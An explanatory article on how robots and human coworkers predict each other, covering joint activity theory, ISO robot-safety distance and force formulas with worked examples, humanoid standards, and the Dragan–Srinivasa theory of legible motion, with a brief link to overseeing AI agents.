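# Mutual predictability between robots and human coworkers, and what it teaches about overseeing AI agents

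## What does it mean for a robot and a coworker to be predictable to each other?

A person and a machine are mutually predictable when each can anticipate the other well enough for them to coordinate. The idea comes from the study of human teams, and engineers now apply it to robots that share a room, a bench or a single workpiece with people.

A worker might assemble gearboxes at a bench with a robot arm on the far side. The arm holds the housing while the worker fits bolts, then turns it to bring up the next face. *A Collaborative Robot-Assisted Manufacturing Assembly Process* (2024) proposes such a role, a "third hand" for an assembly worker, modeled on a real industrial application. The worker needs to know whether the arm will turn the housing or let go and fetch a bracket, what route it will take above the bench, when it will start, and what it will do if an elbow gets in the way. The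 arm's control software likewise has to estimate which bolt the worker will fit next, where the worker's hands will pass, when the worker will finish, and whether the worker will freeze, pull back or push the arm away if startled by it.

People also make most of these forecasts about each other. Sebanz and Knoblich (2009), writing on how people act together, sort them into the "what", "when" and "where" of a partner's action, with "what" including the intention behind it. A worker's forecasts about a robot depend on a mental model, which is the worker's beliefs about what the robot can do, what it is trying to do and how it will react. Those beliefs may be wrong, and the worker may not find out until the robot's arm moves.

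A robot arm is a chain of rigid links with motors at the joints and a gripper or tool at the end. A mobile robot travels through a building, usually on wheels. A cobot, short for collaborative robot, is an industrial robot with built-in limits on power and force so that it can operate near people, which makes it slower and restricts it to lighter loads. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Cobots made up 10.5% of the 541,302 industrial robots that factories installed in 2023 (IFR, *How Robots Work Alongside Humans*). IFR (2026) put 2025 shipments of professional service robots, which work outside factories, at almost 250,000, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

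### How closely they share the work

The word "cobot" describes hardware and gives little indication of how much a person and a robot have to anticipate each other. Many cobots run in set-ups where nobody interacts with them directly. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, therefore focuses on the collaborative application, a robot process in which the person and the robot occupy the same safeguarded space for at least part of the sequence. How much they share within that space varies widely.

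In the loosest arrangement, a robot and a coworker share space but no task. EU-OSHA's example is a worker who passes a mail delivery robot in a hallway. Each needs to predict roughly where the other will be over the next few seconds, but has little need to know the other's larger purpose, such as what the robot is delivering.

When a robot and a worker take turns on the same workpiece, the exact path matters less, because one stands back while the other acts. The difficulty is in the handover, when the worker has to judge whether the arm has finished and, for example, whether it seated the bearing or stopped halfway. A worker who misjudges this reaches in too early or stands idle.

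Mutual prediction is hardest when a person and a robot work on the same part at once. If they lift a heavy casting together and one tilts it early, the load shifts before the other can correct, so each has to forecast the other's movement continuously. *Redefining End-of-Life* (2026), a review of automation for taking apart and rebuilding electronics, lists real-time motion prediction and intention recognition among the requirements for this level of collaboration.

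The literature has no settled names for these arrangements, as *Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021) warned. "Cooperation" varies most in meaning. In the third-hand paper, it means taking turns in a shared workspace. In IFR's *What Are Cobots?* it means working at the same time on a shared task, and EU-OSHA applies it to a robot and a worker who share a goal but carry out independent tasks. Anyone comparing two studies of "cooperation" has to check what the people in them physically did.

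EU-OSHA, drawing on the IFR, reports that a large share of the cobots now in use work beside people either independently or in sequence. So the most demanding kind of prediction is needed less often in factories than the word "collaborative" suggests, though both organizations expect closer forms of collaboration to spread.

### Interpredictability and common ground

The theory behind mutual predictability started with Herbert Clark's 1996 account of how two people manage to talk to each other. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended it to relay races, highway traffic and the coaching of high-school football. They call an activity joint when the parties intend to work together and what each one does depends on what the other does, which excludes two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms.

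They call mutual predictability "interpredictability" and treat it as a duty as well as an ability. Each party has to predict with reasonable accuracy what the others will do next, how long it will take and how difficult it will be. Each also has to act in a way that lets the others make these predictions. A shared script helps a good deal, partly because it makes a failure to act informative. If the arm always turns the housing after the fourth bolt, and this time it stays still, the worker has reason to suspect that its sensors registered only three.

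Interpredictability depends mostly on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and can count on each other to share. They bring some of it to the job through training, conventions and familiarity with each other's habits. More comes from what has happened so far in the job and from the present state of the work, which both can inspect. A relay runner need only call out "stick", because the runner ahead already knows what the hand-off involves. But common ground decays, and Klein, Feltovich and colleagues describe it more as continual checking and repair than as a stock of facts.

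Drivers on a highway are strangers with no common goal beyond getting home unhurt, yet they coordinate at speed through rules, brake lights and turn signals. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights, which in effect warns everyone else to stop relying on their usual predictions. According to *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), organisations with high staff turnover similarly use explicit procedures in place of the familiarity that their people never have time to build. A new worker and a robot are probably more like those drivers than like a relay team, so they have to rely on fixed sequences and standard signals where old colleagues would rely on knowing each other.

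The signals depend on what both works call the Basic Compact, a mostly tacit agreement to coordinate, to repair misunderstandings and to give notice before dropping out. Keeping this agreement means giving up some efficiency. In an example from Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, Bob follows Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. To be predictable to him, Alice has to drive more slowly, stay out of gaps that he can't follow her through, and forgo a shorter but more complicated route. A robot also gives up some efficiency when it moves in a way that helps an onlooker predict it.

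In 2004 the researchers thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into such a compact. Their example was route-finding websites, which could compute the shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveller already knows. The example is now dated, since a language model can ask the traveller which landmarks are familiar, but a robot arm that repeats a fixed program still doesn't ask its coworkers anything.

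### The ten challenges, and the trouble with adaptable machines

Klein, Woods and colleagues turned the theory into ten requirements for any machine meant to act as a team player. A decade later, in *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) grouped most of them under properties that an engineer can design for. The table lists the requirements and the properties.

| Challenge | What the machine has to do | Property in *Coactive Design* |
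|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | Take on a role in the joint work and signal when it can't fulfil it | Predictability |
| 2. Adequate models | Track what the others intend and whether they are in difficulty | Predictability |
| 3. Mutual predictability | Act predictably, and predict teammates | Predictability |
| 4. Directability | Change course when people redirect it | Directability |
| 5. Status and intentions | Make its state, targets and upcoming actions obvious | Observability |
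| 6. Interpreting signals | Read the signals that others give | Observability |
| 7. Goal negotiation | Revise goals with others when the situation changes | Directability |
| 8. Collaboration | Treat every plan as tentative and open to others' changes | Runs through the whole method |
| 9. Attention management | Direct people to what matters without flooding them | Observability |
| 10. Cost control | Keep down the time and effort that coordination takes | Not directly addressed |

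In their third challenge, Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that "by making agents more adaptable, we might also make them less predictable." People readily hand a task to a simple mechanism that behaves the same way every time and whose workings they can see. Once a machine adapts to its operator's habits, the operator can no longer be sure what effect a given habit will have, and may become reluctant to adapt in return. Klein, Woods and colleagues offered this as an argument, without measurements.

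IFR (2020) describes an industrial robot that changes the angle of its gripper to match the angle at which a worker presents a part. Because the robot follows the worker, nobody can predict exactly how it will move, so the company running it has to make sure that its full range of possible motion is safe. IFR expected few such applications soon in most of manufacturing, which depends on repeatability.

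How predictable a robot is depends, though, on what one is trying to predict. When a gripper always moves to meet the part, its path is hard to predict, but it will very reliably take the part. That is worse than a fixed program for the safety engineer, who has to bound the path, but could well be better for the worker, who mainly wants the part taken. So the warning seems right for a machine that changes its goals, or changes its methods for reasons nobody can see, and weaker for one that adapts its methods to serve a constant, visible goal.

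Klein, Feltovich and colleagues favoured setting explicit bounds on how a machine adapts. People write policies that limit what it may do, and a separate mechanism enforces them, so the limits hold even if the machine's own program is faulty. A robot arm might choose its own gripper angle but never cross a line on the worker's side of the bench. This makes the machine predictable in the ways people worry about most and leaves the rest of its behaviour flexible.

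### Observability, predictability and directability

Observability and directability are the two older design principles. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) defined observability broadly, to include seeing both what the automation is doing and what it will do next. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson and colleagues made the second part a separate requirement, predictability. They define observability as making the relevant parts of one's status and knowledge visible to others. Predictability means acting so that others can reasonably rely on one's actions when they plan their own. Directability means being able to influence what others do, by anything from a command to a well-timed warning.

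Each property applies to the worker as well as the arm. The worker has to be observable to the arm's sensors, and the arm has to take the worker's likely actions into account when it plans.

A 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, which Johnson and colleagues reread in these terms, shows that having one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others. A team of scientists was working through a robot in a distant desert. They couldn't watch it carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to work out what had gone wrong. They also didn't understand why it had made certain decisions, and they had no authority over some of its actions. A live video feed would have helped with the missing context, but it would not by itself have explained a decision or let anyone overrule it.

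Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide just enough observability, predictability and directability to support the particular ways the parties depend on each other, because too much information can do as much harm as too little. The framework is still in use, and *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) draws fourteen design heuristics from it and related research.

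### From action to goal, and from goal to action

*Coactive Design* acknowledges that it uses "predictability" for two different things, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) separate in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. One is inferring a goal from an action, as when someone sees a person pour coffee beans into a grinder and infers that the person wants coffee. The other is inferring an action from a goal, as when someone who already knows that the person wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder.

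Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can work out a robot's goal from its behaviour so far. Predictability, in the strict sense, is how closely the behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the two to handwriting. People take care to write legibly when a stranger has to read the page, but in a diary they use their usual scrawl, which is what a friend would expect.

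If two boxes of screws sit side by side on the bench, an arm that reaches straight for the right-hand box moves predictably, but for much of the reach a watcher can't tell which box it will reach. An arm that swings out to the right first reveals its goal early, but looks slightly odd to anyone who already knew the goal. Which motion is better depends on what the worker knows. A veteran who knows the sequence may prefer the straight reach, while a newcomer, or anyone on a line where the order keeps changing, benefits more from the exaggerated one. Functional motion is planned only to reach the goal without hitting anything, regardless of what either worker knows. Dragan and Srinivasa define mathematically both how predictable a motion is and how well it reveals its goal, assuming that observers expect efficient movement.

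EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, recommends that the start and course of a robot's movement be visible, predictable and logical, partly because a cobot that relies on limiting its force for safety usually has to touch someone before its protective stop triggers.

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input. It has no body, but it raises the same problem, because the person overseeing it has to anticipate its plan from text and records of its actions. Researchers have already used joint activity theory to study cooperation with AI software. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) based a questionnaire on the theory and tested its scales in three studies with 409 participants. One of the studies involved a large language model.

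## What protects factory workers when prediction fails?

Safety rules for industrial robots require the arm either to be able to stop before it touches a worker or to keep any contact below limits on force and pressure. The rules account for the chance that a worker will walk straight at the arm at any moment, so they do not rely on the worker and the robot predicting each other.

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with an accident at a Ford plant in Michigan on 25 January 1979. Robots there picked parts from shelves, and the automated inventory system had developed a fault. A robot struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker who had gone in to fetch parts by hand. A fence, or a sensor that stopped the robot, would have protected Williams regardless of what he expected it to do next.

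ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition already listed four ways for a person and a robot to share a space. The robot can hold still while the person is there, or the person can guide it by hand. The other two methods are speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Both let the robot keep moving by itself near a person, so they are the ones that must protect the person when a prediction is wrong.

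### Keeping enough distance to stop

In speed and separation monitoring, a scanner or camera measures the gap between the robot and the nearest person. The control system compares that gap with the protective separation distance, the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop before contact. If the gap gets too small, the robot slows down or stops. Slowing is often enough, because a slower robot needs less room to stop.

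The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016, and *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it as a sum of six distances:

S<sub>p</sub> = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>

S<sub>h</sub> is how far the person travels during the system's reaction time and the robot's braking. S<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, and S<sub>s</sub> is how far it travels while braking. C is how far part of the body, usually a hand or arm, can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z<sub>d</sub> and Z<sub>r</sub> allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

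Suppose the arm at the gearbox bench moves at 1.0 m/s, its safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The table compares this with the same arm moving at 0.25 m/s and stopping in 0.1 seconds. In both cases, the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm slows at a constant rate.

| Distance | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.32 m |
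| Robot's travel during reaction | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.0125 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Both position uncertainties | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| **Protective separation distance** | **1.19 m** | **about 0.66 m** |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the 1.19 m. Slowing the arm helps mainly because it stops sooner, which gives the person less time to reach it. But even an arm that is barely moving would need 0.46 m of separation, and a worker fitting bolts into a housing while the arm holds it is much closer than that. So for the closest kind of collaboration, the arm has to either stand still or be safe to touch.

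The result also depends heavily on the walking speed the engineer enters. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. With the paper's other values (a robot at 0.3 m/s, 0.08 seconds to react and 0.15 to stop), the distance is about 0.35 m if the arm brakes evenly. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, it would be about 0.53 m.

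### How bad is the worst case?

The figure of 1.6 m/s is a walking speed from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards on all kinds of machinery. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), does not cover running, jumping or falling, and applies to people aged 14 and over. Someone running toward the gearbox arm at 3 m/s would need 1.75 m of separation, but the formula gives 1.19 m.

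So the rules do make a very crude prediction about people, which is that they walk. ISO defends its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". This prediction differs from the others in this subject because engineers fix it in advance for everybody, so nobody has to work out what a particular worker intends.

The 2024 edition replaced one from 2010. SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with the sensor maker's manager for safety standards, dates its publication to 21 November 2024 and mentions new allowances for measurement tolerances. ISO also renamed several terms, so "intrusion distance" became "reaching distance associated with a protective device". Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the basic formula:

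S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

K is the person's approach speed, T the total time until the machine is safe, D<sub>DS</sub> the reaching distance, and Z the supplement for measurement error and similar factors. K is 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm and 1.6 m/s for walking, but engineers may also use 1.6 m/s for a reaching arm if the calculated distance is more than half a metre.

The change that matters most for robots concerns hazards that move. The new edition adds a calculation for moving machinery when nobody knows which direction the person will come from. It includes an extra distance, S<sub>M</sub>, for how far the hazard itself shifts after the safeguard trips:

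S<sub>M</sub> = v<sub>0</sub>T − (d/2)t<sub>m</sub>² + (a/2)t<sub>SRP/CS</sub>²

Here v<sub>0</sub> is the machine's starting speed, d its deceleration, t<sub>m</sub> the braking time, a its possible acceleration and t<sub>SRP/CS</sub> the response time of the safety controls. For the gearbox arm at a steady 1.0 m/s, S<sub>M</sub> is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 m, which equals the sum of the 0.10 m and 0.15 m of robot travel in the older formula. The formula's last term accounts for a machine that is still speeding up when the safeguard trips, so the worst case now covers the robot's behaviour a little more fully, as well as the person's.

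### Limiting the force of a touch

Power and force limiting allows contact and restricts how hard it can be. As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, the engineer starts from the largest force that a given body region may receive, converts it into a limit on energy, and converts that into a limit on the robot's speed. The model treats the body region as a spring:

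E<sub>max</sub> = F<sub>max</sub>² / 2k  and  v<sub>max</sub> = √(2E<sub>max</sub> / μ)

F<sub>max</sub> is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body region, and μ is the combined effective mass of the robot (m<sub>r</sub>) and the body region (m<sub>h</sub>), where 1/μ = 1/m<sub>r</sub> + 1/m<sub>h</sub>.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hand has a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and an effective mass of 0.6 kg, and that the robot's effective mass is 10 kg. The robot may then move at up to about 0.68 m/s, mostly because a free hand is light and gets knocked aside. If the hand is resting against the bench and can't recoil, only the robot's mass counts, and the same force limit reduces the permitted speed to about 0.16 m/s.

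The standard, as Hartmann and colleagues describe it, separates transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps it against something. An annex gives force and pressure limits for both types of contact for 29 body regions. Pressure needs its own limit because a sharp corner can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. Designers therefore round off edges and enlarge or soften the surfaces that might hit someone.

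A worker who misjudges such a robot may still get bumped. The method limits the harm from a wrong prediction but does not make predictions more accurate. A startled worker may well trust the arm less afterwards.

### Why ISO stopped speaking of collaborative robots

ISO published the revised ISO 10218 in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The revision absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. Before that, a company integrating a robot into a production line had to combine a general standard with a separate specification, as Hartmann and colleagues explain. The formula for the separation distance is now in a mandatory annex. The annex of body-region limits is still formally informative (not mandatory), though the main text refers to it. Integrators now have to measure the forces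 and pressures of possible contacts.

The new edition also replaced the terms "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation" with "collaborative application", which covers the workpiece, the program and the surrounding equipment as well as the robot. The change matters because a certificate for the arm alone cannot cover the hazards of what it carries. An arm that meets every force limit with an empty gripper becomes dangerous when it picks up a sheet of metal with a raw edge.

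Many shared workplaces are outside the standard. According to ISO's catalogue entry, *Robotics* (2025), Part 2 excludes healthcare, service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. Other rules are therefore needed for hospital delivery robots and for the hazards of a humanoid's walking.

### What assuming the worst costs

This kind of protection makes robots move slowly and stop often. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes the usual practice of running a robot at one constant speed, low enough for the most restrictive collision that could happen at that workplace, even though that collision may never happen. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), by Parma, Tonola and colleagues, attributes unnecessary halts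 in standard separation monitoring to conservative assumptions, such as a person moving at constant velocity.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 75% of the German robot installation firms surveyed said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. They named ISO/TS 15066 most often. These firms sell robot installations, so their answers are better evidence of what frustrates them than of how much the rules reduce output.

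Bajrami and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation, tried to recover some of that output in two working factory cells. A laser scanner in each cell monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot slows when someone enters the warning field and stops when they reach the protective one. A larger protective field gives the robot more room to brake, so it can run faster, but people who are only walking past keep triggering it. A smaller field avoids those stops but forces the robot to run more slowly. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is set up.

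The researchers therefore installed a camera, recorded where people went over several shifts, and used software to distinguish work at the cell from passing traffic. They replayed the recorded movements against each permissible field and chose the one that would have lost the least time to stops and slow running. This cut the safety distance in one cell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. The 9% is at best a rough indication, because there were only two cells and the underlying data are confidential. Bajrami and colleagues contrast it with work by Scalera and colleagues, who reported cutting task times by up to 60.8% compared with a static version of ISO/TS 15066. Scalera's system adjusted the zones continuously, but it required the person's position to be already available to the robot, and such systems are rarely used outside simulation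 or the laboratory.

The most useful feature of the Fraunhofer design is that the camera does not control the robot. It makes a recommendation, a safety engineer reviews it, and the certified scanner still protects the workers. If the camera misreads people's movements, the field may be badly chosen, but it still has to meet the separation requirement. The companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell otherwise.

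This is probably the right relationship between prediction and protection. Better forecasts of human movement can reduce stops and save time, while a simpler mechanism keeps people safe when the forecasts are wrong. But the researchers found no test customers for this arrangement beyond the two companies, and both were reluctant to change a safety set-up that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

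### When stopping is not safe

Stopping a robot doesn't always make it safe, although everything so far has assumed that it does. An arm bolted to a bench is nearly always safe when stopped, because its brakes hold it in place. But a two-legged humanoid stays upright only by making constant small corrections, so if an emergency stop cuts its power, it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO's *Robotics*, committee draft ISO/CD 25785-1, covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

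The separation formula has no term for a robot falling over. A humanoid 1.7 m tall that topples like a plank can hit someone standing 1.5 m from its feet, well outside the 1.19 m that protects a worker from the gearbox arm. The humanoid could instead crouch or sit down under power before switching off, but if that took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.36 m between the alarm and the robot coming to rest. Even when it stands in place under power, a humanoid keeps moving its joints to balance, so it isn't still in the way a braked arm is.

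Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including control methods for handling hardware failures and falls. The review also found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Manufacturers are not waiting for the standards to catch up, and Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to work outside safety cages within 18 months. Koetsier argues that a robot that has to resort to collision avoidance has already gone wrong at an earlier stage. That may be true, but factory safety rules are written for what happens after something has gone wrong, and workers can't use a robot's record of good decisions to predict where it will fall.

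In its original proposal for the new standard, ISO noted that its standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial sites. The new standard was a working draft in June 2025. By mid-2026 ISO had opened a consultation on the committee draft, which is still several stages short of publication. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026. Part 1 of the ISO standard covers only the robot, and a second part, on installing such robots in a workplace, will follow.

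China is developing its own standards for humanoid robots. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Zhou and Zhang reported in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) that on 2 December the ministry announced a one-week consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including standards for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids.

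In the European Union, the law will take effect before the technical standards are ready. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. According to a trade-magazine guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), none of the five ISO texts it examined on humanoids and legged robots had been published. The revision of ISO 13482 was in its final approval stage, and ISO 25785-1 had no publication date. Manufacturers will therefore have no harmonised standard that fully defines safety when they have to show that a walking humanoid is safe. The rules also depend on the job, so the same humanoid may come under one set on a production line and another as a service robot. The guide advises companies to decide where the robot will work, what it will do and whom it will meet before they talk to a manufacturer.

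## Can a person tell a robot's goal from the way it moves?

Safety rules protect a worker who doesn't know where a robot arm is going. But to get much done beside it, the worker has to guess which part it is reaching for, preferably before it gets there. People can often do this from the movement alone. How early they guess correctly depends on the arm's path, and at least as much on how they expected the arm to move.

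*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) set out the standard theory of legible and predictable motion. Before then, roboticists tended to assume that a robot that moved as expected would also make its goal clear. Dragan and Srinivasa then showed how a robot could use the theory's formulas to plan its movements.

### How a watcher works out the goal

The theory assumes that observers expect efficient movement, an idea from developmental psychology called the principle of rational action. Infants show surprise when an action doesn't fit its apparent goal, and Dragan and Srinivasa cite evidence that people expect the same of robots.

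What counts as efficient depends on a cost function, C, which assigns a number to every possible path. The simplest choice is the length of the path that the hand takes. Watchers expect cheap paths, so the predictability of a path ξ (the Greek letter xi) is

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

Each extra unit of cost divides this score by about 2.7.

For legibility, the watcher has to infer the robot's goal from its motion. Once the hand has moved from S to Q, the watcher estimates how likely each candidate goal G is, given the path so far. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, this probability is proportional to how likely the goal seemed beforehand multiplied by how likely a robot with that goal would be to take this path from S to Q.

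To get the second of these numbers, Dragan and Srinivasa take all the routes from S to G, count each one in proportion to exp(−C), and work out what share of the total begins with the path that the watcher has seen. Adding up every possible route is impractical, so they approximate the sum using only the cheapest way of finishing. The result is

P(G | ξ<sub>S→Q</sub>) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C[ξ<sub>S→Q</sub>] − V<sub>G</sub>(Q)) / exp(−V<sub>G</sub>(S))

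Here ξ<sub>S→Q</sub> is the path so far and C[ξ<sub>S→Q</sub>] is its cost. V<sub>G</sub>(Q) and V<sub>G</sub>(S) are the lowest possible costs of reaching G from Q and from the start, S. P(G) is how likely the watcher thought G was before the robot moved, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the candidate goals add up to 1.

The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, leaving only the robot's progress toward each goal to compare. The more the robot has reduced the cost of reaching a goal, the more probable that goal becomes. This imaginary watcher therefore never penalizes the robot for a wasteful path.

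The legibility score is an average of the true goal's probability over the whole movement, with more weight on the beginning:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G<sub>true</sub> | ξ<sub>S→ξ(t)</sub>) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G<sub>true</sub> is the robot's actual goal, ξ(t) is the hand's position at time t, and f(t) is the weight given to that moment. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero as the hand arrives. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

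### The two boxes of screws, with numbers

Suppose the arm's hand starts at (0, 0) and the two boxes of screws are at (1, 4) and (−1, 4). The robot is reaching for the right-hand box, shorter paths count as better, and the watcher initially thinks the two boxes are equally likely to be the goal.

Halfway along the straight path, the hand is at (0.5, 2). The right-hand box is then √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.06 away and the left-hand box is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.50 away. Both boxes were equally far from the start, so only the difference of 0.44 matters. The watcher's probability for the right-hand box is 1/(1 + exp(−0.44)) ≈ 0.61, which is only a little better than chance.

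The table compares this with two paths that swing out to the right before heading straight for the box. The legibility scores are for a hand that moves at a constant speed.

| Path passes through | Probability of the right-hand box at that point | Length relative to the straight path | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), on the straight line | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 0.64 |
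| (5, 2) | 0.86 | 2.39 | 0.75 |

The modest swing seems worthwhile, since it makes the watcher noticeably surer for only 11% more travel. The exact figures depend on the scale of C. Halving the unit of distance raises the straight path's figure from 0.61 to 0.71, because every detour then adds twice as much to C. In effect, the scale represents how strongly the watcher expects the robot to move efficiently, and someone has to choose or measure it.

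To find a legible path, Dragan and Srinivasa start with the most efficient one and repeatedly make small changes that raise its legibility score. The resulting path curves away from the wrong object. Animators have long exaggerated movements for the same reason, but here the exaggeration comes from the optimisation without anyone programming it in. The closer together the objects are, the more the path has to bend. To distinguish the two goals, the optimiser may move the hand closer to a nearby obstacle than a watcher would expect.

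### Why exaggeration needs a limit

The path in the last row of the table has the best score of the three, which is a problem because the hand swings out to (5, 2) and travels 2.4 times as far as it needs to. A real person would probably start to wonder whether the robot was broken or had a different goal entirely.

Part of the problem is that the formula considers only the two boxes, with no option for "neither", so any probability the left-hand box loses goes to the right-hand one. The wasted distance has already cancelled out of the formula. The score also measures time as a fraction of the whole movement. After 2.5 units of travel, the watcher's probability for the right-hand box is about 0.76 on both curved paths. The wild swing scores higher largely because 2.5 units is a quarter of its path but more than half of the shorter one.

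When the cost function is path length, the gain levels off, and the probability can't exceed 0.88 however far out the hand swings. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly used a different cost function, the squared speed of the hand summed over the movement. They proved that with this function and two goals, an optimiser can raise the score indefinitely by making the motion ever stranger.

Their remedy, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, introduced, is a cap on cost:

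C[ξ] ≤ β

The robot looks for the most legible path among those whose cost function value is at most β. This set of paths is called a trust region because the formula for the watcher's beliefs is only trustworthy inside it. The cap keeps the robot away from movements for which the formula is wrong, but it doesn't correct the formula. The value of β has to come from tests on people because the theory doesn't supply one.

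### What viewers made of the videos

For their first experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out so that the eyes couldn't reveal the goal. In each video, the dot, robot or human reached for one of two objects close together, along a path that scored well on either predictability or legibility. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated the match from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

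Correct guesses about the goal scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong guesses scored zero. Legible motion averaged 6.75, compared with 5.73 for predictable motion and an expected 2.5 for random guessing. People also rated predictable motion as matching their expectations better, by 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the type of motion explaining about 2% of the variation in each measure. The legible path helped less when a human performed it. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect people have such firm expectations about human arms that even a slightly odd reach makes them hesitate.

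The experiment on the limit used only the dot. It compared seven versions of the dot's movement, the efficient path and six with β doubling from 10 to 320, and collected 297 usable responses. Guesses improved up to β = 40 and then stopped improving. Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that guesses would get worse again at high values, but they did not get significantly worse.

At β = 320, however, people tended either to stop the video almost at once or to wait until the end, so the measure could easily have missed confusion in the middle. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of the movement, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence, with wrong guesses counted against it, was higher at β = 40 than at β = 320 or for the efficient path. The people who saw β = 320 were also more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

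This is decent evidence that exaggerating a movement helps up to a point and then starts to confuse people. But it comes from a dot on a screen with two possible destinations, and a value of 40 there doesn't show how far a real arm should swing.

### Five people, five expectations

The results for HERB didn't fit the theory. Viewers found its legible reach at least as close to their expectations as its direct reach. When they drew the path they expected, some drew straight lines and others drew something like the legible reach's exaggerated curve.

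To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people, none with a technical background, how they thought HERB would reach for the object. They got five different answers:

- HERB's hand is too big to go straight in, so it would come from the right to avoid knocking over the other object.
- It would also come from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a person.
- It would move one joint at a time, so the hand would follow two straight segments.
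- It would grasp the bottle from above, which would suit its hand better.
- It would push against the other object and use it as a prop.

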